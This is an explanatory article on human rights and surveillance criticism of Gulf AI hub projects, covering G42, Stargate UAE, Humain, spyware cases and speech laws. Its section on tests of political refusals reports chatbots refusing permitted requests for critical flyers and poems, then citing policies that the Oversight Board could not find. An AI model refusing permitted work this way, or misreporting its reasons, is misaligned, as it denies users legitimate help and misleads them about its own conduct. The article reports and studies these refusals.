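# Human rights and surveillance criticism of the Gulf states' AI hub projects

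## The Gulf AI projects and the groups that object to them

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, are spending heavily to become a world centre for artificial intelligence. They intend to sell compute, meaning access to the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. American firms supply the most advanced chips and expect to be the main tenants. Human rights organisations object because both governments have a record of spying on and jailing their critics, and because neither country has an electorate that can stop its rulers from using the new data centres for the same purpose.

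The Gulf states have no joint AI hub programme, though journalists often write about "the Gulf" as a single hub. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the bloc of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, does not run the data-centre projects. The UAE is building under an agreement between its government and Washington, while Saudi Arabia is building through a company that its sovereign wealth fund set up. The two countries seek deals with the same chipmakers and customers. Evidence about Emirati conduct therefore does not support criticism of a Saudi company, or the reverse.

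The Gulf attracts AI projects with its money, its energy and its location between Europe and Asia. Its governments have sovereign funds to invest and need to make their economies less dependent on oil. In the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says AI firms in the region want to power this century's economy with compute, as Gulf oil companies powered the last century's. American companies, meanwhile, are running short of places to build at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, Jesse Marks's September 2026 analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and an Annenberg survey in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Electricity grids are another obstacle, and the International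 Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

The Gulf states also offer investors speed. The UAE's incentives for foreign companies include lighter regulation, low taxes and long-term visas, according to the BBC. In Abu Dhabi, a member of the ruling family chairs the company that builds the data centres, and residents have no vote they could use to delay a site. Investors may see this as an advantage, but it is also a substantial part of what critics object to.

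### Owners and sizes

The Emirati effort centers on G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs the company. Reddy (2025), in *Tahnoon bin Zayed features in TIME100 AI 2025 list*, also identifies him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser. He chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund of about $1 trillion, and Gulf Business' *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* puts the assets under his control at more than $1.4 trillion. Critics repeatedly point out that the president's security adviser also chairs the company building the country's AI infrastructure, and that G42 has links with earlier surveillance firms.

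G42 also holds the majority of Khazna, an Emirati company that builds and runs data centres. Khazna had 29 of them in the UAE in 2025, according to the BBC. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Emirati investor. In July 2026 MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, one of the largest funds of its kind, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg story from early September.

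The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The biggest Emirati plan is the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles and powered by nuclear, solar and gas. It also notes that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

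Stargate UAE, one part of that campus, is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips with a first phase of 200 megawatts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named it after Stargate, its data-centre programme in the United States. G42 is the builder, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate the site, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI Plan 1 GW Cluster in Abu Dhabi*. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco supplies the networking. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

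The first phase is only 4% of the campus, but it is still very large. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public tracker of big data centres, estimates that the first 200 megawatts would have the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $7.6 billion. It estimates that the full gigawatt would have the computing power of about two million H100s and cost $37.9 billion. Epoch AI thinks it likely that G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

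The UAE still had few chips in December 2025. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reports that Khaldoon Al Mubarak told a conference that month that the country had a "couple of thousand". Al Mubarak heads Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that has backed G42. He was optimistic, according to the article, because Washington had just granted G42 an export licence to buy advanced American chips, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest.

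Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in 2025. Humain builds data centres and is developing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and, as Fattah and colleagues report, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Abu Dhabi, 6 gigawatts complete with chips would cost well over $200 billion, so the Saudi total is still an ambition without funding behind it. Foreign cloud companies have more modest plans. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom by 2028, and Microsoft announced that in November 2026 it would open a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centres in one country from which it serves customers.

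The Emirati project's backers present it as a public good. *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI's launch statement of May 2025, describes the partnership as the first in a scheme "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide and to support its use in government, health care, education and other sectors. The phrase about democratic values is easy for critics to attack because the UAE is a hereditary monarchy without political parties.

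### The 2026 strikes and the state of construction

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. On 1 March a data centre in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, caught fire after being struck by what the company called "objects". Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) described the damage to the region's reputation as a safe place for computing. In all, the March attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain, after Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". Amazon's service in the region was still disrupted in September.

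Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed the site. The site is near Al Dhafra, an air base outside Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops.

The campus plan appears to be changing as a result. Six people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, told Reuters that the UAE was revising it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 11 September 2026). Four said that a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single site. Officials were considering air defences and underground construction, and two sources said that facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be built inside mountains. All six spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision. G42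 replied that work was progressing as planned but that the project's specifics were under "continuous review".

If the mountain detail is right, Emirati planners expect to use some of this capacity to store the state's own secrets alongside the work of foreign tenants. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has similarly said that Stargate UAE itself could, once complete, connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models.

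There was no public report by early December 2026 that the first phase had opened. Al Mubarak had promised it for the third quarter of 2026, but by early September Khazna was promising the fourth. Epoch AI's tracker, updated on 18 November, still listed the site as under construction with no working capacity, though its latest satellite image was a year old by then. Its date of 1 December for the first 200 megawatts is a projection. The site is probably still a large building site, close to its first operation and perhaps a few months late. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, while G42 said in October 2025 that it would need three years.

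The Gulf governments have shown no sign of retreating, and in 2026 the Trump administration made it easier for G42 to buy chips. Foreign partners are more cautious. Fattah and colleagues note that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad. They also quote Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, who warns that without long commitments from Western cloud companies the projects risk becoming "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Most of the criticism therefore concerns how the data centres could be used once they are running, since there is very little past use to assess.

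### The critics

The objectors are a loose collection of groups with different concerns and aims. Regional rights groups are closest to the subject. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights supports activists and journalists in the Gulf and neighbouring countries. SMEX, in Beirut, works on digital rights in the Arab world, and the European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights (ECDHR), in Brussels, presses European institutions on Gulf abuses. All three work from outside the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where the authorities do not tolerate independent human rights organisations. Their evidence therefore tends to come from exiles, court cases, leaks and the examination of hacked phones, and seldom from inside the companies they write about.

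Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have larger research staffs and have documented arrests and trials in both countries for decades. Access Now, an international group that defends rights online, works on spyware, censorship and internet shutdowns.

Policy researchers often begin instead with American security. They ask whether chips in Abu Dhabi could end up serving China, and how much of its AI capacity the United States should place under another government's jurisdiction. Officials have shared the worry about China. In 2025 the BBC, citing Reuters, reported that the Stargate deal was still waiting for security clearance because Chinese staff or technology might be present in Emirati data centres. The safeguards that the U.S. Department of Commerce described at the launch address such concerns. They are meant to stop technology from being diverted and to vet who gets access to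 the compute, but a data centre could pass these checks and still serve a government that imprisons people for what they write.

Other critics, inside the AI industry, fear that an authoritarian government could gain power over frontier models, the most capable AI systems, or over the companies that make them. Gulf state-backed investors are significant backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which puts some of these critics in the awkward position of working for companies that have accepted Gulf investment.

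*In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025), a short statement published in July by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, is a fair example of the rights groups' case. It responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, a deregulation programme released two months after President Trump's tour of the Gulf. The Centre points out that activists have campaigned for more than a decade for tighter export controls, especially on cybersecurity technology, because buyers have repeatedly used such tools to intimidate and harm human rights activists, journalists and academics. In the Centre's view, the US government was loosening controls just as AI was about to make that surveillance stronger.

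The Centre's Gulf example is Humain. It argues that language models affect what people can find out and how they understand events, and that they can also produce smears and false stories in bulk. It concludes that the investment in Humain "will further restrict the online civic space" without human rights due diligence, in which a company itself checks how a project could harm people and how to prevent that harm.

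That "will" is a prediction. The Centre names no case in which Humain's model or a Gulf data centre has harmed anyone, which is unsurprising because Humain was then a few months old. The decade of campaigning was about tools that break into phones and networks, and the argument is missing a step that connects them to data centres full of general-purpose chips, which are a different kind of technology. The Centre's demand is moderate, since it asks for safeguards and commitments rather than an end to the projects.

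The critics make four claims. They say that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have long spied on dissidents and journalists, often with spyware, software secretly installed on a phone or computer to read its contents or switch on its microphone. They expect AI to make repression cheaper and more widespread, letting a state that now watches selected people sort through a whole population's data. They warn that local speech laws will limit what chatbots can tell users and what researchers in the Gulf can publish. They argue that hosting so much of the world's compute gives an unelected government power over the data inside it and over the companies that come to depend on it.

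## DarkMatter, ToTok and Pegasus: the spying record and what AI could add

The charge that Gulf governments spy on their critics is better supported than the critics' other charges. Three managers of an Emirati hacking programme have admitted breaking the law, and English judges have held the ruler of Dubai and the Saudi state responsible for hacking phones. Other well-known cases rest on journalism or on claims that no court has yet tested.

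### Project Raven

Around 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a cybersecurity company in Maryland, to build a surveillance programme called Project Raven. CyberPoint recruited Americans for the work, some of them from the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying. Its US licences let it defend Emirati networks but not hack anyone. In the winter of 2015–16 the UAE moved the programme to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that the American rules did not directly bind. DarkMatter then allegedly used a tool called Karma to break into dissidents' iPhones without the owner tapping on anything. The federal judge Immergut (2025) set out this history in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, a ruling in a lawsuit against DarkMatter. American judges must take the plaintiff's account as true when ruling on such motions, so her summary is not a finding of fact.

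Raven's targets included activists, journalists, rival foreign leaders and supposed political enemies, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022). The foundation, an American digital rights group, represents the plaintiff. Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* reported that Raven also hit targets in the United States. The public learned of the programme in 2019 from a Reuters investigation.

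In September 2021 three former Raven managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay a combined $1.685 million and cooperate with prosecutors, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*. They admitted breaking the main US law against hacking and the ban on selling sensitive military technology, according to the Center for Justice and Accountability's *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*. They also lost their security clearances for life. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. Morrison Foerster's *Prosecuting Project Raven* called the deal "extraordinarily lenient".

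The deal is the strongest evidence about Raven, since the men who ran it had every reason to admit as little as possible. It does not prove that Raven spied on any particular activist, so Loujain al-Hathloul, who campaigned for Saudi women's right to drive, still has to show that it spied on her. She alleges that DarkMatter took private data from her iPhone, including during a trip to a conference in the United States in late 2017. Emirati officers arrested her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where, she says, interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private messages. She is now out of prison but cannot leave Saudi Arabia.

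Her lawsuit is moving slowly. Immergut dismissed the first version in March 2023 because the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. In August 2025 she let the hacking claims in an amended version go ahead but rejected a claim that the three men had taken part in a crime against humanity. The defendants asked for an early appeal, arguing in *Defendants' Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal and Stay Pending Appeal* (2025) that the decision would affect online businesses worldwide and touched on the alleged acts of US allies. DarkMatter Group (2025) filed its answer in October 2025. It confirmed that Baier had held supervisory posts there from about January 2016 to November 2019, and denied or said it had no knowledge of nearly everything else. EFF still presented the case as open in November 2026.

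### ToTok

ToTok was a messaging app from an Emirati company, available worldwide. App stores removed it in 2019 after a *New York Times* investigation. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* recounts the newspaper's findings that the app tracked users' conversations, movements and relationships, and allowed unauthorised access to their devices. The newspaper reported that the UAE government used it to spy on millions of phones.

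The evidence on ToTok comes from news reports and, unlike the evidence on Raven, is not backed by admissions. If the reports are right, ToTok matters more than Raven for judging what AI might do, because whoever ran the app could collect messages from all its users at once. Users installed the app themselves and handed over their messages by using it, whereas Raven's operators had to break into phones one target at a time.

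### Pegasus and the English judgments

The Israeli company NSO Group makes the spyware Pegasus, which can read a phone's contents and track its location. NSO has repeatedly said it sells Pegasus only to states. In 2016 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined text messages sent to Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner. Marczak followed the links in the messages under controlled conditions and traced the software behind them to NSO.

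That showed that someone had tried to infect Mansoor's phone with a product only governments could buy. The messages alone could not identify the sender, though the UAE was the obvious suspect. Access Now's *Motion to Appear as Amici Curiae* (2023) adds that DarkMatter's spyware also targeted him. Mansoor is serving a long prison sentence, and Arab Center Washington DC notes that the evidence against him came from his emails and WhatsApp messages with groups such as Amnesty International.

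Saudi agents killed the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate on 2 October 2018. According to SMEX, forensic investigations found that Pegasus had been used to monitor his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, and other associates before and after the killing. NSO's chief executive said in 2019 that no NSO product had targeted Khashoggi. That denial covers his own phone but not those of the people around him. Arab Center Washington DC writes that the Saudi government used what it learned from those phones to trap him. This is plausible, but the infections alone do not show how the killers planned the murder.

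SMEX also writes that Pegasus infected al-Hathloul's phone, but her lawsuit attributes the hack to Karma, a tool from a different company. The error matters for anyone who wants to hold a supplier responsible, though it changes little about the UAE's conduct.

English courts have made the strongest findings about this spying. In a 2021 family case, the High Court found that Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had approved Pegasus attacks on his children's mother and on people close to her. Citizen Lab researcher Bill Marczak gave evidence and faced two days of cross-examination. The judge accepted that there was strong evidence that three phones had been hacked and that three more probably had been.

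In January 2026 the High Court ruled against Saudi Arabia in a case brought by Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London whose YouTube videos mocking the royal family had drawn more than 345 million views. In June 2018 he clicked on links in text messages that posed as news alerts and a delivery notice. Marczak later found that neither of his iPhones could install updates, a known effect of Pegasus, and that the messages led to servers belonging to a single NSO customer, whose six publicly known targets all had a clear connection to Saudi Arabia. In *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the judge, Saini (2026), concluded that the kingdom or its agents had directed or authorised the hacking. He also held the kingdom responsible for a physical attack on al-Masarir in London in August 2018. The court awarded al-Masarir £3,025,662.83, according to his solicitors, Leigh Day (2026).

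Saudi Arabia did not appear at that hearing, but its lawyers had disputed the hacking before another judge in 2022, when the kingdom was still claiming immunity. He considered their evidence and found against them on the balance of probabilities. This makes the judgment stronger evidence than judgments against absent defendants usually are, because in most such cases nobody has argued the other side. It is unclear whether al-Masarir will ever collect the money, since Saudi Arabia had paid none of the legal costs that the courts had already ordered.

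More such findings may follow. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two that Bahraini immunity did not block a suit by two dissidents in London, as Solicitors Journal's *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi* reported. The men say Bahraini agents put spyware on their computers around 2011. Bahrain denies this, and the ruling only allows the case to proceed.

### From DarkMatter to G42

Critics connect this history to the new data centres through G42, the builder of Stargate UAE. The Wire China, a business magazine, reported in late 2023 that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, became head of a DarkMatter subsidiary in 2015, and that he and G42 had helped to create ToTok. The subsidiary was called Pegasus but was separate from NSO's spyware of the same name. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to develop technology for smart cities and public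 safety.

Presight, an arm of G42 that sells data analysis to governments, is the clearest example of current police work. Its chief technology officer, Zhou Xiaodong, had worked at Xiao's DarkMatter subsidiary. He said in a 2023 video that "law enforcement is our main pillar". That year Presight showed a robotic police dog and a forensic product for processing the contents of phones, laptops and servers. Presight had contracts with the UAE government, the police of the Maldives and the capital of Kazakhstan.

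G42 denies any connection with DarkMatter. In its printed reply to The Wire China, it did not mention DarkMatter and spoke more generally of "responsible AI solutions" and partners with shared values. The careers of Xiao and Zhou make the denial hard to accept if "connection" includes people, but they do not show that G42 took over DarkMatter's hacking tools, contracts or list of targets. Speaking to the magazine, Marczak asked whether G42's capabilities served both the company and the intelligence services. The question would be fair even if Xiao had never worked for DarkMatter, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42.

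### Cameras in Dubai, Riyadh and NEOM

Spyware is used for targeted surveillance, in which someone first decides whom to watch. In mass surveillance, the state collects everyone's data and then uses software to pick out people to examine more closely. Both Gulf states already carry out some mass surveillance in their cities.

Dubai's police launched Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", in 2018. SMEX says the network had 300,000 cameras by 2023, with software that recognises faces, reads number plates and analyses behaviour. It also takes in feeds from malls and hotel chains. ECDHR's *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* attributes hundreds of arrests for "suspicious" activity to the system and criticises the secrecy of its criteria. The criticism is sound, but the same secrecy means outsiders cannot tell how many of those arrests were connected to politics. Abu Dhabi has its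 own programme, which builds biometric checks into everyday transactions.

Arab Center Washington DC reports that the Riyadh municipality has installed more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior". The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019, oversees the national AI strategy. Its 2023 ethics principles generally prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance, but they have no legal force and SDAIA has no power to enforce them. This is not evidence that SDAIA itself watches anyone.

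NEOM, the $500 billion city that Saudi Arabia wants to build in its north-west, is weaker evidence than Dubai's cameras, which already monitor a real population. ECDHR describes a command centre in NEOM that combines cameras, sensors and biometric gates to map how people behave and flag anomalies. But most of NEOM does not exist yet, and ECDHR itself calls it a "vision".

Face recognition errors are also a danger. The technology makes more errors with darker-skinned women, and migrant workers, who make up 88% of the UAE's residents according to Arab Center Washington DC, are badly placed to contest a false match.

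### The cost of reading everything

AI's most obvious contribution to mass surveillance is to make reading messages cheap. In an illustration with invented round numbers, ten million people each send 50 messages a day, or 500 million in total. If one person can read 1,000 messages a day, a government would need 500,000 readers, more than any Gulf state could hire. Language models process text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. At 50 tokens a message, the day's messages come to 25 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, processing them all would cost $2,500.

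The conclusion would hold even if the price were wrong by a factor of ten. People would still have to check the messages the model flagged, but 500 readers could do that if it flagged one in a thousand. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, also argue that AI sharply reduces the money and labour that surveillance takes. They compared six systems in countries ranging from the United States and Britain to China and Russia, but none in the Gulf.

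The same arithmetic weakens the case against the data centres, because reading messages takes so little compute. A small model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) performs about 20 billion calculations per token, or 5 × 10²⁰ for the day's messages. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so about fifteen chips would be enough. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone is to have the computing power of about 253,000 such chips. Even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, the job would take less than 1% of that phase, and the "couple of thousand" chips that the UAE already had in December 2025 could do it. Video takes far more computing than text, but Dubai's camera network was running years before anyone announced Stargate UAE.

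A government also has to get hold of the messages, which doesn't require chips. WhatsApp and similar apps use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. This is why states buy spyware. According to rights groups opposing NSO in a US appeal, the company argues that Pegasus is vital to avoid "Going Dark", meaning that investigators lose access to encrypted messages (covered in MLex's *Encryption vital to privacy, public security* (2026)). A language model doesn't break the encryption, but it can read public posts, ordinary text messages, anything that passes through an app the government controls, and the contents of phones that officers have seized or hacked.

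AI is therefore likely to affect the old, targeted spying first. An infected phone yields years of messages that somebody has to read. If software reads them, the same team of officers can follow many more people. Presight already sells a product for analysing the contents of seized devices. Extending this to the whole population would require another ToTok, or a law forcing existing apps to give the state access to users' messages.

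### What the data centres would add

Critics often skip these steps. The foreign policy analyst Langlois writes in *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE* that Gulf investors "will use AI advancement to exert greater control over their populations", citing the UAE's record as a police state. That record is good evidence of what these governments want, but much weaker evidence about whether an American-built data centre would help them get it, especially when Chinese companies already sell smart-city and surveillance technology in the region. Langlois also lists urban planning among the low-risk uses of AI, which is questionable given where Dubai put its cameras.

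The projects clearly improve G42's standing. ToTok and Project Raven had been public knowledge for about four years when OpenAI announced its first partnership with G42 in October 2023, and Microsoft later invested $1.5 billion in the company. Partners with that much at stake have reasons not to ask about Presight's customers. Critics can object to this as complicity without showing that more dissidents will go to jail, but that is a different argument from the claim that the chips will strengthen repression.

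Centralised data is a more serious addition. Sania and colleagues list the centralisation of government records, and their reuse by police, among the features that let AI systems serve authoritarian ends. Larry Ellison hopes Stargate UAE will connect every Emirati government agency to advanced AI, which would be a step towards such a system if the agencies' records end up in one place. How much of that data the security services could see would depend on the law and the operators' contracts.

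The projects may also add expertise, which is what the UAE was buying when it hired Americans for Raven. SMEX, though critical, sees a benefit in AI that companies develop in the region. Western systems handle Arabic dialects badly, and social media platforms have wrongly removed a great deal of Arabic speech as a result. Better Arabic models would reduce these errors, but they would also make it easier to read private messages written in those dialects.

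## A ChatGPT for the UAE: speech laws, chatbots and AI researchers

In early 2026 OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions, Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026), a Semafor article. OpenAI officials confirmed only part of this, telling Semafor that the new version was for the Emirati government's use. The political details came from unnamed sources. One, who had worked on the project, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That account does not show that OpenAI agreed to this. The parties were still settling the details, including whether there would be any content restrictions.

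OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model for the UAE because training a new one would cost too much. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. Engineers typically give the model questions with the answers they want, or score the answers it produces, and a training program then adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This can teach a model the Emirati dialect, but it can also teach it to describe a petition for reform as a security threat. Readers would struggle to notice such a political change because the answer would look as complete as any other.

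A refusal notice is easier to spot. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE and to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Users would then see a message saying that their request had run into a legal restriction. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting them. That user would get no answer but would learn that the law was the reason, and could look elsewhere.

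### OpenAI's own rules

When OpenAI launched its programme for foreign governments in May 2025, it was unclear how far it would customise ChatGPT for them, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). OpenAI gave a partial answer in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on the day of Semafor's report. It promised that adapting ChatGPT to a country could change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If it left out content for legal reasons, it promised to say in each affected response what type of information it had removed and why.

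If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT cannot follow the monarchy's line. But the promises apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and a version that G42 helps to build for Emirati officials may not count as one. Under its broader "red lines", which cover every deployment, OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or the erosion of "participation in civic processes". A chatbot that quietly favoured the ruling family might break the rule on manipulation, but OpenAI would have to enforce that rule against its own customer. The statement did not mention the UAE, and the only pilot it named was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the national curriculum.

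By early December 2026 neither company had announced that the Emirati version was finished, but their business together had grown. On 2 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, according to the state news agency's report in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). One brings OpenAI's models to the state oil company ADNOC, and another will help the state fund Mubadala analyse investments. In a third project, the Abu Dhabi government is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) that the pilot already handles food imports and that officials still make the final decisions.

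None of this work requires a chatbot with political opinions. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership had begun early in 2026. The timing matches Semafor's report, but it does not show that the permit system and the tuned ChatGPT are the same project.

The remaining agreement matters more for speech because OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will promote OpenAI's models in Emirati government, business and education for five years. If a politically tuned model were included, it could reach students as well as civil servants. OpenAI also has a financial reason to please Abu Dhabi. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) noted that the company was seeking a very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors when Altman signed.

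### Criticism as a crime

The Emirati law that bears most directly on chatbots is a 2021 decree on rumours and cybercrime. Anyone who spreads false news online, or news that contradicts official announcements, faces at least a year in jail and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). The minimum penalty doubles if the post turns public opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis. Prosecutors can also charge people who mock the state or its leaders. If a chatbot accurately reported something the government had denied, a user could break the law by posting its answer.

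Prosecutors have used the counter-terrorism law against peaceful organising. In a mass trial that began in 2023, an Abu Dhabi court tried at least 84 people for forming an advocacy group in 2010 and signing a petition for reform in 2011. Sentences ranged from ten years to life, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025*. In March 2025 an appeal court upheld the convictions of 53 defendants, including the academic Nasser bin Ghaith and Ahmed Mansoor, the campaigner whose phone had been targeted by hackers. In June the Federal Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of 24 other cases and imposed life sentences, bringing the number of defendants serving life to 67.

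Mansoor already had a ten-year sentence from 2018 for his social media posts. The poet Abdul Rahman al-Qaradawi recorded a video in Syria criticising the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi authorities, and was outside the UAE when he posted it. Lebanon arrested him and extradited him to the UAE in January 2025 on charges that included "spreading false information". At the end of that year, he still had no access to his lawyers or family.

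Saudi courts have punished single posts more harshly. The kingdom's 2007 cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Prosecutors can seek much longer sentences under the counter-terrorism law. Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, received a 34-year sentence in 2022 for tweets and retweets supporting activists. Judges later cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for posts on accounts with about ten followers in total. After an appeal, the court reduced his sentence to 30 years in prison.

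These cases help explain why a company with staff and customers in the Gulf would restrict its chatbot. But they concern what people published or organised, and none of these defendants went to prison for asking a chatbot a question or for its answer.

### Tests of political refusals

American chatbots were already reluctant to criticise the Saudi leadership without any special version for the Gulf. The best measurement comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the content decisions of Meta, Facebook's owner. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six American and Chinese companies. Its researchers asked each model for content such as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Five of these, including Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities,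 while the other five have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers used seven prompts and four targets in each place and repeated every request five times, which yielded 13,524 usable responses.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from an address in Australia, so none of the restrictive laws applied to them. Models sometimes cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, but then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Oversight Board found no sign that the policy existed and warned that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

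The gap does not prove that Saudi law caused the refusals, and the Board says that it cannot identify the cause. Taiwan protects speech well, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that models also refuse requests about subjects treated as sensitive in training for other reasons. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a government instead of a flyer, the refusal rate was 41% for both groups. The Board's sample of countries did not include the UAE.

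Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for the main Gulf-built models. These are Falcon, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi; Jais and K2 Think, which Abu Dhabi's AI university developed with partners including G42; and Allam, a Saudi model that Humain now offers. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' prediction about Humain's model therefore remains untested.

Such a test would take little effort. If one model refused 14% of requests and another 34%, researchers who put 200 varied requests to each would expect about 28 refusals from the first and 68 from the second, a gap too wide to be due to chance. They could compare the Emirati ChatGPT with the global version in the same way if they had access to it. Slanted answers would take longer to find because people would have to read and judge them.

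### Researchers and conferences

Critics also worry about the scientists the Gulf states are recruiting. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both score far below the world average on the Academic Freedom Index, which rates countries from 0 to 1 based on experts' judgments. The index covers freedom to research and teach, exchange of findings, university autonomy, campus surveillance and scholars' freedom to speak in public. It does not rate AI research separately, so a country can score badly because of how historians and political scientists are treated, even if its engineers work undisturbed.

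The best-known case involving a foreign academic fits that pattern. In May 2018 Emirati officers arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student at Durham University, at Dubai airport after he had researched the country's security policy. That November a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him within days. Hedges denies that he was a spy and says his interrogators forced him to confess. He was studying the security services, a much more dangerous subject in the UAE than machine learning.

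There is no well-documented case of the UAE or Saudi Arabia jailing an AI researcher for AI research. The two leading universities offer attractive working conditions. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded by Abu Dhabi in 2019, offers students generous scholarships and publishes widely. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah, has taught men and women together since it opened in 2009, when most Saudi universities separated them.

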